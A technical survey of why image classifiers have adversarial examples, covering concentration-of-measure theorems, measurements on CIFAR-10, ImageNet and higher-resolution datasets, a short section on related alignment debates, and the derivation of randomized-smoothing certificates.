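The two-step argument works wherever α falls quickly. Mahloujifar and colleagues give as examples Gaussian distributions, the uniform distribution on a cube, and any distribution with independent coordinates when the size of a change is measured by the number of coordinates it alters. In the last case, if a 32×32 color image consisted of 3,072 independent values and a classifier erred on 1 percent of such images, changing 128 values in each image would be enough to make it err on at least half of them. Changing 169 would be enough for 99 percent. Neighboring pixels in photographs are far from independent, so these numbers do not apply to real images.

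Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the argument to training sets, where independence is a more natural assumption. Each training example is one coordinate, and the bad region contains every training set from which a given deterministic learning algorithm produces a model with some unwanted property, such as misclassifying a particular input. If 1 percent of random training sets of 60,000 examples lie in this region, an adversary who sees the whole training set can raise the probability of landing there to 99 percent by replacing at most 743 examples with others that are also correctly labeled. The theorem does not give an efficient way to choose the replacements.

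*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2018) reaches a similar conclusion using Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. The inequality says that turning the data distribution into another distribution requires moving probability an average distance of at most σ√(2K), where σ is the natural noise level of the data and K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the new distribution differs from the old. If the new distribution is the data restricted to the error region, K equals ln(1/μ), where μ is the error rate. The average distance from an input to an error is therefore at most σ√(2 ln(1/μ)), which is 3.0σ for a 1 percent error rate. The result covers every data distribution that satisfies the inequality, including Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each coordinate, in any number of dimensions.

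### Theorems that apply to perfect classifiers

All these results require the model to make some errors already. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) replaces that condition with a limit on how concentrated the data can be. Inputs are images in the d-dimensional cube, with values between 0 and 1, and the probability density of a class never exceeds U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and one spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube's volume has U = 1,000.

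Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. The rest of the cube is then large enough for concentration to apply directly, so only a small volume lies farther than t from it. Multiplying this volume by U limits the share of the class that can lie there. A random member of the class is therefore either misclassified already or within ℓ2 distance t of an input with another predicted label, with probability at least

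1 − U·exp(−πt²)/(2πt).

The original theorem has 2π instead of π in the exponent, an error that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues correct from the paper's own proof.

For U = 1 and t = 1, the probability is at least 99.3 percent in any dimension. A change of length 1 is tiny in a 224×224 color image. But the bound depends heavily on U. Suppose a class fills only a cube with side 0.9, which still seems very spread out. Then U is 0.9^(−d), and the theorem guarantees nothing until t reaches about 10 for a 32×32 color image and 71 for a 224×224 one. Both distances amount to changing every color value by 0.18, so the higher dimension no longer strengthens the guarantee. Whether real images are spread out enough has to be measured.

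The norm also matters. For an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the bound guarantees nothing even when U = 1. A better proof would not fix this, because some classifiers resist changes this small on most inputs. For example, a classifier that checks only whether one particular color value exceeds one half splits the cube in half, and changing each value by at most 8/255 can alter its output on only about 6 percent of the cube.

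Shafahi and colleagues also show that adding dimensions does not always make a task more fragile. If we replace each pixel of a handwritten digit with a b×b block of identical pixels, the dimension grows by a factor of b² and every ℓ2 distance between digits grows by a factor of b. Any classifier for the small images works on the large ones if we first average each block, and any classifier for the large images works on the small ones if we first enlarge them. The best achievable robustness, measured in ℓ2 distance, is therefore b times as large, which corresponds to the same change per pixel.

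*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) makes an assumption about the process that produces images rather than the images themselves: a smooth generator turns a random Gaussian vector, called the latent vector, into an image. If moving the latent vector by a distance r never changes the image by more than Lr, concentration in the latent space carries over to the images. For example, if a classifier divides the generated images equally between two labels, more than 95 percent of them lie within 2L of a generated image with the other label. In a latent space of 100 dimensions, two random latent vectors are about 14 apart, so 2 is a short distance. The bound is useful only if L is small, and a generator that produces sharply different images from similar latent vectors has a large L.

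### Errors in noise and errors nearby

Gaussian noise gives the isoperimetric argument a distribution that researchers can sample. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, add noise with standard deviation σ per coordinate to one image and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model misclassifies. If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within

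−σΦ⁻¹(μ)

of an error, for any model at all. For a 1 percent error rate the distance is 2.3σ, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives 0.23. In a 32×32 color image, the noise itself has a length of about 5.5.

This theorem applies to the noisy copies, not to the original image. Suppose a model makes errors only on inputs more than 5.7 from the original. With σ = 0.1, about 1 percent of noisy copies are that far away. A typical noisy copy is only 0.16 from an error, while the original image is 5.7 from the nearest error. The formula −σΦ⁻¹(μ) gives the original image's exact distance to the nearest error only when the boundary of the error region is flat.

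Ford and colleagues therefore tested the flat-boundary prediction on image classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model misclassified 1 percent of noisy copies, and compared it with the distance to the nearest error that a gradient-based attack could find. For most images, the distance was close to the prediction. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, the model classified 0.1 percent of noisy copies with σ = 0.08 as a miniature poodle. If the boundary were flat, the nearest poodle error would be at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189, and an attack that could choose any label found an error at 0.024. The error that a noise test finds may therefore not be the nearest one.

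They also started attacks from the noisy copies, where the theorem does apply, and found errors at distances close to the largest the theorem allows. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, made the CIFAR-10 model more robust mainly by reducing its errors on noisy inputs.

The link makes noise a useful check on defenses. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defenses that other researchers had already broken, and none reduced errors in Gaussian noise. But the link does not hold for every defense. One adversarially trained classifier for handwritten digits resisted small perturbations but was only 78 percent accurate under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 97 percent for an ordinary model. Earlier work had found that this classifier seemed to round pixel values to black or white, which makes its boundary far from flat.

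### Which changes count as adversarial

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) distinguishes three definitions of an adversarial example. Let f be the classifier, c the function that gives the correct label, x the original input and x′ the perturbed one.

- Under the error-region definition, f(x′) ≠ c(x′): the model is wrong about the new input.
- Under the prediction-change definition, f(x′) ≠ f(x): the model's answer has changed.
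- Under the corrupted-instance definition, f(x′) ≠ c(x): the model's answer differs from the correct label of the original input.

The three definitions agree if the model was right about x and the perturbation is too small to change the correct label, but they differ in the theorems. A perfect classifier for the two spheres, with its boundary at radius 1.15, has no adversarial examples under the error-region definition because it misclassifies no point on either sphere. Under the other two definitions, every input has an adversarial example just over 0.15 away, in the empty space between the spheres. If an attacker moves a point by 0.3 from the inner sphere to the outer one, the classifier gives the correct new label, but both definitions still count the change as adversarial.

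Gilmer and colleagues and Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition, so their theorems do not cover a perfect classifier. Shafahi and colleagues compare the new prediction with the original class, so their theorem can cover one. It also applies to people, since a person who sorts images into "cat" and "not a cat" is a classifier. Most of the cube is visual static that nobody would call a cat, so if cat pictures met the assumptions with U near 1, a change of length 1 would be enough to make almost any of them stop looking like a cat. People's judgments are far more stable than that, so cat pictures must be too concentrated for the theorem to give a strong conclusion. Because the theorem applies to every possible classifier, it cannot explain why neural networks are more fragile than human vision.

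### Finding the errors

An isoperimetric proof shows that an error lies nearby, but not in which direction. Shafahi and colleagues note that a model could still be safe in practice if its adversarial examples are computationally hard to find. They also consider a classifier that can answer "don't know" on most of the cube. An attacker might then be unable to produce a wrong label, but could still push inputs into the "don't know" region.

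The difficulty of finding nearby errors has done little to protect standard networks. Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the spheres with ordinary gradient steps. According to Daniely's 2025 paper, Daniely and Schacham proved that gradient descent with small enough steps finds the adversarial examples in their random networks. These results depend on how networks compute, which the isoperimetric argument does not cover.

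Limited computation can also be an obstacle for the defender. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient to identify it, but no efficient statistical-query algorithm (a broad class of learning algorithms) can find it. Zhao concludes that the sphere argument probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. This seems right, because the networks trained on spheres had errors closer to their inputs than the theorem required, and photographs do not spread evenly over a sphere.

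### The argument in debates about alignment

Davis's essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), posted on the forum LessWrong, uses the ellipsoid network to argue that training can produce a model that is almost always right without learning the simple rule behind the data. A person would notice that every point has a length of 1 or 1.3 long before seeing a million of them. Davis worries about AI systems that search for actions a learned function rates highly, because a function that is reliable on ordinary inputs may fail on the unusual ones that a powerful search finds.

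The essay revisits a 2018 exchange between two alignment researchers. Eliezer Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to leave "weird squiggles" in whatever it learned. He thought a powerful intelligence could find them and no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them. Paul Christiano thought that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, but that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data. Davis leans cautiously toward Christiano, citing work by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo in which perturbations designed to fool adversarially trained models also changed what people saw. Random perturbations of the same size did not affect people's judgments.

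The sphere experiments partly support both sides. The ellipsoid network became perfect with 50 times as much data, as Christiano's view would suggest. The ReLU network, trained on the same amount of data, still had errors near typical inputs. The ellipsoid network had the right form for the task built in, and nobody knows how to build in the right form for a concept such as a good outcome.

One commenter doubted that the sphere example matters, because categories such as "profitable business plan" may have boundaries too intricate for any robust classifier to exist. Davis replied that a network that distorts a boundary as simple as a sphere will probably also distort a complicated one. Another commenter objected that adversarial training needs a list of permitted attacks and correct labels for the attacked inputs. There is no obvious list for a superintelligent system that can change anything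 in the world, and adversarial examples may also fool the people who label the inputs.

A commenter pointed out that generative models also face this problem if we keep only samples with a very high score. Otherwise they seem to avoid it, because they draw typical samples instead of searching for extreme ones. If the high-scoring samples make up one part in 10¹⁰⁰ of the distribution, the training data almost certainly contain none of them, and we can infer almost nothing from the model's average accuracy about how it handles them.

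The isoperimetric inequality matters when an attacker can move an input only a short distance, because it shows that a short distance may be enough to reach an error. A system searching freely over plans has no such limit. It can reach an error at any distance if the error exists and the search leads there, so the alignment concern would remain even if every theorem about nearby errors failed on real data.

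## What measurements on real images show

The theorems about nearby errors assume that data are spread widely through the input space, but photographs may not be. If each class occupies a small part of the space, well away from the others, some classifier could resist every small perturbation. Researchers have tested this by measuring how photographs are distributed and by attacking networks trained on the same photographs at different resolutions.

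### When a robust classifier can exist

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that one condition is necessary for a robust classifier to exist and that another is sufficient. The inputs lie in a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. A classifier is robust if it errs on at most a fraction δ of inputs, even after an attacker moves each input by up to ε.

If such a classifier exists, at least one class must have all but a fraction δ of its probability in a region with volume at most C·exp(−dε), where C is the volume that the classifier assigns to the class. The proof bounds the volume of inputs that lie more than ε inside the edge of the assigned region, since an attacker cannot push these out. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, removing a layer of thickness ε leaves the largest share of the volume when the region is the whole ball, so at most (1 − ε)^d of the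 volume remains.

For d = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, the class must fit into less than 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume assigned to it. This is easier than it sounds, because shortening every side of a 3,072-dimensional cube by 1 percent leaves only 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume. A class can therefore pass this test and still look very spread out.

Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", although theorems based on concentration of measure may guarantee nothing for its data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoid this confusion by calling it "localized".

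Localization alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could occupy the same small region. One is guaranteed if the classes are also separated. Suppose that each class has a region containing all but a fraction δ of its members, and that at most a fraction γ of its members lie within 2ε of another class's region. Then some classifier has an error rate of at most δ + γ under attacks of length ε. It assigns a point to a class if the point is within ε of that class's region and no other's. The proof does not show how to learn this classifier from data.

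Pal and colleagues give an example in which the impossibility theorem for the sphere places no limit on robustness. The first class lies within 0.1 of a fixed point P, with every distance from P equally likely, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere evenly. Because there is very little surface near P, this requires a density that grows without bound there. A flat boundary around the first class is robust when the dimension d is large. An attack of length 0.01 changes the label of a tenth of the first class and almost none of the second.

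A robust classifier can exist even if the classes aren't small in every direction. In another of their examples, the coordinates run from −1 to 1. The first class is a thin slab in which the first coordinate stays close to zero and all the others vary freely. The second class is a similar slab in which the second coordinate stays close to zero. If each slab is 0.001 thick, some classifier errs on at most 2.1 percent of inputs under attacks of length 0.01, in any number of dimensions.

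### Searching for errors that are hard to reach

For a given error rate, concentration of measure forces some minimum share of inputs to lie within a set distance of an error. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimated that minimum for real datasets by searching for regions that hold a few percent of the images and take in as few others as possible when expanded by that distance. The minimum can be no larger than the share of images in any such expanded region.

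For ℓ∞ perturbations, the researchers grouped the most densely packed training images into clusters, covered the clusters with boxes, and treated everything outside the boxes as errors. On CIFAR-10, one such error region contained 5.9 percent of the test images, and 18.1 percent after they enlarged it by 8/255. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7 percent of images without an attack and 53.0 percent under attack, while a region with 14.2 percent of the images grew to only 29.2 percent. The gap was much smaller on the handwritten digits of MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. The network failed on 10.7 percent of images under attack, and the enlarged region contained 8.3 percent, so concentration could still explain most of the failures on MNIST.

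Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, ruled that out with a simpler kind of region, the half-space, which is everything on one side of a plane. They first tested the method on Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, where a region with 5 percent of the probability is known to grow to at least 26.0 percent when every coordinate may change by up to one standard deviation. The half-space method found a region that grew to 26.4 percent, while the box method found one that grew to 89.8 percent. On MNIST, the half-space method found a region that grew from 1.25 to only 1.75 percent when each pixel could change by up to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel, it found one that grew from 5.2 to 6.3 percent.

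A region that depends on only one color value may grow only slightly, because a single value varies across photographs by far more than eight brightness steps. Concentration therefore does not rule out a CIFAR-10 classifier that classifies about 94 percent of images correctly under attack.

It may not be possible to train that classifier, because all its errors would have to lie in a region chosen only for growing slowly. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, illustrate the problem with two Gaussian clouds, one for each class. The region that grows least lies on the far side of one cloud, where every input obviously belongs to that cloud, whereas a sensible learning method makes its errors between the clouds.

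Zhang and Evans restricted their search for error regions to those with ambiguous labels. They used a version of the CIFAR-10 test set in which many people had labeled each image. Their measure of ambiguity is 1, minus the share of people who chose the official label, plus the share who chose the most popular alternative. It is 0 when everyone agrees with the official label and 1 when an alternative is equally popular. Images that leading networks misclassified scored much higher than random sets of images. When Zhang and Evans required the error region to be similarly ambiguous, their estimate of the best achievable robustness fell well below the earlier estimates. Ambiguous images may therefore limit robustness on CIFAR-10 more than concentration does.

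### The same pictures at higher resolution

MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain only tiny images, so these estimates cannot show what happens as the input dimension grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large images to several resolutions, which changes the dimension but not the subject. They used three datasets. VegSeed has photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, Food-30 covers 30 kinds of dish, and ResynthDB has pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to identify the generator.

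They first measured how much of the input space each class occupies. For each class, they fitted a box around the images, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed

λ = −ln(V)/d,

where V is the volume of the box. The geometric mean of the box's sides is then e^(−λ), compared with 1 for the cube of all possible images. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32×32 pixels to 2.91 at 96×96, so the typical side fell from 0.45 to 0.05. The other datasets showed the same trend.

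Most of this shrinkage is unrelated to the differences between classes. For the whole VegSeed dataset, λ rose from 0.43 to 2.31, probably because neighboring pixels become more alike at higher resolution. The typical side of a class's box, relative to the box around the whole dataset, fell only from 0.69 to 0.55.

The estimate at 96×96 is also uncertain. VegSeed has only 300 photographs per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered copies of each, or roughly 30,000 images per class in 27,648 dimensions. With so few images per dimension, the shortest sides of the box come out too short. If the images were independent, this would account for about 0.4 of the 2.1 rise in λ. Altered copies of the same photograph are not independent, so the error could be larger.

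Even the lowest of these values makes the impossibility theorem for the cube vacuous. A class in a box this small has a density of at least exp(λd) somewhere, so the theorem guarantees nothing unless the mean squared change per coordinate exceeds about λ/π. At the average λ for VegSeed classes at 32×32, this threshold is 0.25, which allows changing every color value by one half, enough to turn any picture plain gray. Real attacks need a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

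The classes therefore meet the necessary condition for a robust classifier. The sufficient condition also requires separation between classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider this generally intractable to check for real images, so they attacked trained networks instead.

They trained 192 networks, one for each combination of three datasets, four resolutions, four architectures, and four kinds of training or defense. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change needed to make it misclassify 90 percent of the images it had originally classified correctly. The table compares the lowest and highest resolutions, with the mean squared changes converted to ℓ2 lengths. "Most robust" means the best network at each resolution, which is not always the same architecture.

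| Dataset and network | Mean squared change, 64×64 | Mean squared change, 400×400 | ℓ2 length, 64×64 | ℓ2 length, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, most robust | 6.67 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, most robust | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, most robust | 7.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.93 | 1.2 |
| VegSeed, CLIP+MLP, no defense | 1.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.73 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 0.29 |
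| ResynthDB, ResNet50, no defense | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the input dimension grows. This is right for the change per pixel, but the ℓ2 length of the whole change usually increases. One example is CLIP+MLP, a small classifier on top of CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. On VegSeed, the mean squared change it withstands is ten times smaller at the higher resolution, but the number of coordinates is 39 times larger (480,000 instead of 12,288). The length of the attack therefore rises from √(1.74 × 10⁻⁶ × 12,288) ≈ 0.15 to √(1.73 × 10⁻⁷ × 480,000) ≈ 0.29.

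The length falls only if the mean squared change drops more than 39-fold. That never happened on VegSeed or Food-30, but it happened on ResynthDB for seven of the 16 combinations of architecture and defense. Generators may leave their traces in fine detail that a very small perturbation can erase or imitate. This would fit the suggestion by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues that the effect is stronger when a task depends on weak cues.

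The geometry of the images does not make the loss of robustness per pixel inevitable. As with the enlarged digits of Shafahi and colleagues, we could average neighboring pixels and give the smaller image to the network trained at 64×64. An attacker would then need at least the mean squared change per pixel that fools the small network, which for VegSeed is 15 times the change that fools the best 400×400 network. This assumes that the averaged images resemble the small network's training images. It would also usually reduce accuracy somewhat, because the networks for small images tended to make more mistakes on clean images. But it shows that more robust classifiers for the large images are easy to build, and that training at full resolution did not produce them.

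The CLIP+MLP row needs a different explanation, because CLIP+MLP resizes every image to 224×224 and its network always receives 150,528 numbers. Image size changes only how many values the attacker controls, which is 12,288 for a 64×64 image. If the reachable perturbations formed a random subspace of the network's input space, the √(d/m) law would require a mean squared change about 12 times as large as for an attacker with full control. The measured change is 10 times as large. Resized images don't form a random subspace, so the agreement may be partly luck.

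### Choosing the wrong label

The attacks discussed so far succeed with any wrong label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also studied targeted attacks, which must produce a particular label. They prove that if the classifier assigns a share V of the cube to the target label, concentration lets the attacker reach it by adding at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the length of the change. If the target is one of 15 equally large regions, this bound is 0.93 in any dimension. If the mean squared change stays fixed as the dimension d grows, the total length grows as √d, and the extra length becomes negligible by comparison.

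This theorem also assumes a limit on the density of each class, so it guarantees nothing for these photographs. Still, attacks that chose the label needed only modestly larger changes to the image. On VegSeed, averaged over target labels, a targeted attack needed 3.8 times the mean squared change of an untargeted one at 64×64 and 2.3 times at 400×400. On Food-30 the ratio fell from 3.6 to 2.6, but on ResynthDB it rose from 3.5 to 3.9. Even for the hardest target label, the ratio never exceeded 6.5, which corresponds to a change about two and a half times as long.

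### Inputs that a network is sure about

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, locate the problem in the network rather than the data. For each class, they study the network's perceptual manifold, which they define as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. To sample from it, they start with an image of random noise and repeatedly change it in the direction that raises the class's probability, keeping every color value between 0 and 1, until the probability passes 0.9.

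For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the samples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 in a 3,072-dimensional input space, compared with about 10 for photographs of a single class. A second estimate, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbors, gave at least 500 for the network's samples and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of 150,528 for a standard ResNet50 and about 20 for photographs. CLIP gave similar results, even when the target caption was a string of random letters.

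From these numbers, Salvatore and colleagues argue that the region a network confidently calls "cat" fills so much of the input space that every picture of a dog lies close to it. They work out the distances in a model where the region is an ellipsoid with k dimensions, centered at a random point of the cube. The expected squared distance from another random point to the ellipsoid is about

(d − k)/6 + max(0, √(k/6) − R)²,

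where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent contributes 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the distance that remains along the ellipsoid's own directions. With d = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for ellipsoids of low dimension to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. (For the latter, the formula gives only 11, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.)

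High dimension appears dangerous in the model, but the predicted distances are far too large to explain adversarial examples. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual limit of 8/255 per color value allows at most 1.7. The predicted distance also depends on the radii as much as on the dimension. If R is close to zero, a full-dimensional ellipsoid is as far away as a single random point, with a squared distance of 512.

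A region's dimension does not determine its volume. The region could vary in every direction and pass close to every image while containing almost no volume, like a net of very fine threads. Salvatore and colleagues chose the radii in their model to match the volume of a real network's region, but they estimated that volume by treating the region as an ellipsoid.

The sampling method also raises the participation ratio, because the search starts from random noise, which has a ratio of 3,072. If a small change to the noise is enough to make a standard network confident, the samples keep nearly all of their original variation, and the ratio stays near 3,072 whatever the shape of the region. If the same search started from images of a single uniform color, which vary in only three dimensions, and needed equally small changes, the ratio would be close to 3.

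The comparison with people has a similar weakness. The value of 10 describes photographs of cats, but people also recognize a cat when every pixel has faint noise. The set of images that people would call a cat therefore extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. The same is true of the set that a robust network labels as a cat, if the network stays confident throughout a small ball around a photograph. So robustness cannot require a low-dimensional set in the strict sense, although it might require one that is very narrow in most directions.

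### Eighteen networks

Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under ℓ∞ attacks of up to 8/255, ranged from 0 to above 70 percent. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios, down to about 250, and their regions were farther from random noise. The search covered a squared distance close to zero for the highest-dimensional regions and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

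In one of the best networks, which had 71 percent robust accuracy, the regions for horses, dogs and deer had participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80, and samples from them looked like the animals. Samples from almost all other regions looked like noise. The recognizable animals are hard to explain as an artifact of the sampling method, because every search started from noise.

But the dimension does not always track robustness closely. A network with 43 percent robust accuracy had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, almost as high as the average for a network with no robust accuracy. That ratio could still fit the pattern if frogs were far less robust than the first network's other classes.

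Two features of the method could also create part of the correlation. First, standard networks reach the 0.9 threshold easily, since they often give photographs a probability above 0.95, but robust networks typically give correctly classified photographs only 0.6 to 0.7. Samples for robust networks must therefore reach a higher probability than real photographs typically do. Second, a search that moves farther from the noise replaces more of the random variation with patterns that raise the network's confidence, which lowers the participation ratio. Distance and dimension may both reflect how hard it is to make a network confident, so they do not independently confirm the theory.

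The correlation does not show what makes the networks robust. Adversarial training might make them robust by lowering the dimension of these regions, or it might have the two effects independently. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to lower the dimension. If a network trained that way, without adversarial examples, became robust, the case for a causal link would be much stronger.

### What training leaves behind

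Other explanations start from how networks are built and trained. Carl-Johann Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proposed one based on the size of the gradient, and a single linear unit illustrates it. Designers usually give each of the d input weights a random initial size of about 1/√d, so that the output stays moderate however many inputs there are. The weight vector then has a length of about 1, but the absolute values of the weights add up to about 0.8√d. An attacker who changes every input by s can shift the output by about 0.8s√d. For s = 8/255, the shift is 1.4 for a 32×32 color image and 9.7 for a 224×224 one.

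If training preserved this scaling, the ℓ2 length of the shortest attack would stay constant as resolution grew, and the mean squared change would fall in proportion to 1/d, or 39-fold between 64×64 and 400×400. For a network that used only the picture's coarse content, the mean squared change would not fall. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured falls between these two predictions, from 6-fold to 23-fold, for the most robust networks. Gradient size may therefore explain much of the trend, but some undefended networks on ResynthDB lost more robustness than it predicts.

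Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, show how dimension can magnify small mistakes in learning. The true label depends on the input's component along one direction, and the model has learned a slightly different direction, at an angle θ. They consider only perturbations that leave the true component unchanged, so a successful attack is always the model's fault. For Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1, the probability that an attack of ℓ2 length ε exists is

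2Φ(ε√d·sin θ) − 1,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z.

If the angle θ between the learned direction and the right one is 8.1 degrees and ε = 0.1, an attack exists for 57 percent of inputs in 3,072 dimensions and for practically all inputs in 150,528. If the model has learned exactly the right direction, no such attack exists in any dimension. To keep the risk from growing with the dimension d, training would have to reduce sin θ at least as fast as 1/√d. The result covers linear classifiers on Gaussian data, so it can only suggest what happens in deep networks trained on photographs.

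Training may also leave mistakes in directions where the data do not vary. Each ordinary training step adds a weighted sum of training inputs to the weights of each first-layer unit. If the inputs lie in a subspace with k dimensions, the part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace keeps its random initial value. For k = 100 in 3,072 dimensions, this part contains 97 percent of the initial weights' squared length. It does not affect the network's output on training or test data in the subspace, so accuracy tests on those data cannot detect it. An attacker can still use it by moving an input out of the subspace. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights at every step, would gradually remove it.

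Pal and colleagues show that a classifier can benefit from such a structure if it uses it explicitly. They build a classifier with proven robustness for classes that lie close to different low-dimensional subspaces. On MNIST, it withstands some perturbations that randomized smoothing cannot certify.

The measured values of λ suggest that high-resolution photographs vary very little in most directions, although they do not lie exactly in a subspace. Training gives a network little information about how to respond to changes in those directions, and their number grows with resolution. This is consistent with the loss of robustness per pixel. But perturbations outside the data's usual directions cannot be the whole explanation. Salvatore and colleagues cite work by David Stutz and colleagues, who also found adversarial examples among inputs that stay within the data's natural variation.

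## How randomized smoothing turns noise into a proof

A network can classify thousands of noisy copies of an input correctly and still have an adversarial example very close to that input. Randomized smoothing gets a worst-case guarantee from random noise by replacing the network's prediction with a majority vote over its predictions on noisy copies. A small adversarial change to the input can flip the network's prediction, but it barely changes the distribution of the noisy copies, so it barely changes each class's share of the vote.

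Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues used tools from differential privacy to prove an early guarantee of this kind. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) then gave the largest radius that can be proved from the vote shares alone.

### Vote, bound, certify or abstain

The base classifier f can be any network. For an input x, the smoothed classifier g returns the label that f is most likely to give after we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

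1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common label, A, as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound on p_A, the true probability that f returns A. The bound holds with 99.9 percent confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return A and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

The copies in step 2 must be fresh because the winning label's share of a small sample is often higher than its true share.

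A user who needs only a label needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds. The procedure abstains if the two leading labels are too close. At σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12 percent of images when it used 100 copies and 1 percent when it used 10,000.

The certificate is useful only if f recognizes very noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues train f on images with the same level of noise. Training on noise did little to protect the networks of Sutton and colleagues, but those networks classified each input directly. Here it is meant to help the correct class win the vote over noisy copies of the input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) shows that certified accuracy drops sharply without this training.

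### Deriving the radius

Suppose f returns A for noisy copies of x with probability at least p_A, and each other label with probability at most p_B. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, so the noisy copies come from a Gaussian centered at x + δ instead of x. The proof assumes nothing else about f, so it considers the worst case, which is the f whose probability of returning A falls the most.

For any point z, we can compare its probability density after the attack with its density before. The ratio is

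exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/2σ² ),

which depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst f gives A its original probability p_A but as little as possible after the attack. It must therefore return A exactly where the ratio is lowest, which is everywhere on one side of a plane perpendicular to δ. If it returned A anywhere beyond the plane, exchanging that region for an equally probable one on the near side would cost A more votes after the attack. This is the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics.

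Only one dimension now matters. Along δ, the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the plane must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x for its near side to hold probability p_A. The attack moves the center of the noise toward the plane by ‖δ‖, which leaves A with probability at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

By the same argument in reverse, no other label can rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). A therefore keeps its lead against every perturbation shorter than

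R = (σ/2)·( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ).

With two classes, p_B is 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or 1.16. At worst, an attack of length 1 cuts A's share of the vote from 99 percent to 63 percent.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that this radius is the best possible given only the vote shares at x. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares at x but a different majority vote at the perturbed input. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about f. If f is linear, smoothing does not change its labels, and R is the exact distance to the boundary.

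### Where the dimension went

The input dimension d does not appear in R because the attack shifts the noise in only one direction. In the other d − 1 directions, the noise has the same distribution before and after the attack, and the worst-case f does not depend on them.

The length of the noise grows with d. In a 224×224 color image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, which is 167 times the certified radius of 1.16. Its component along any given attack direction is typically only 0.5, but the base classifier must still recognize a picture in which every color value has moved by about half of its 0-to-1 range.

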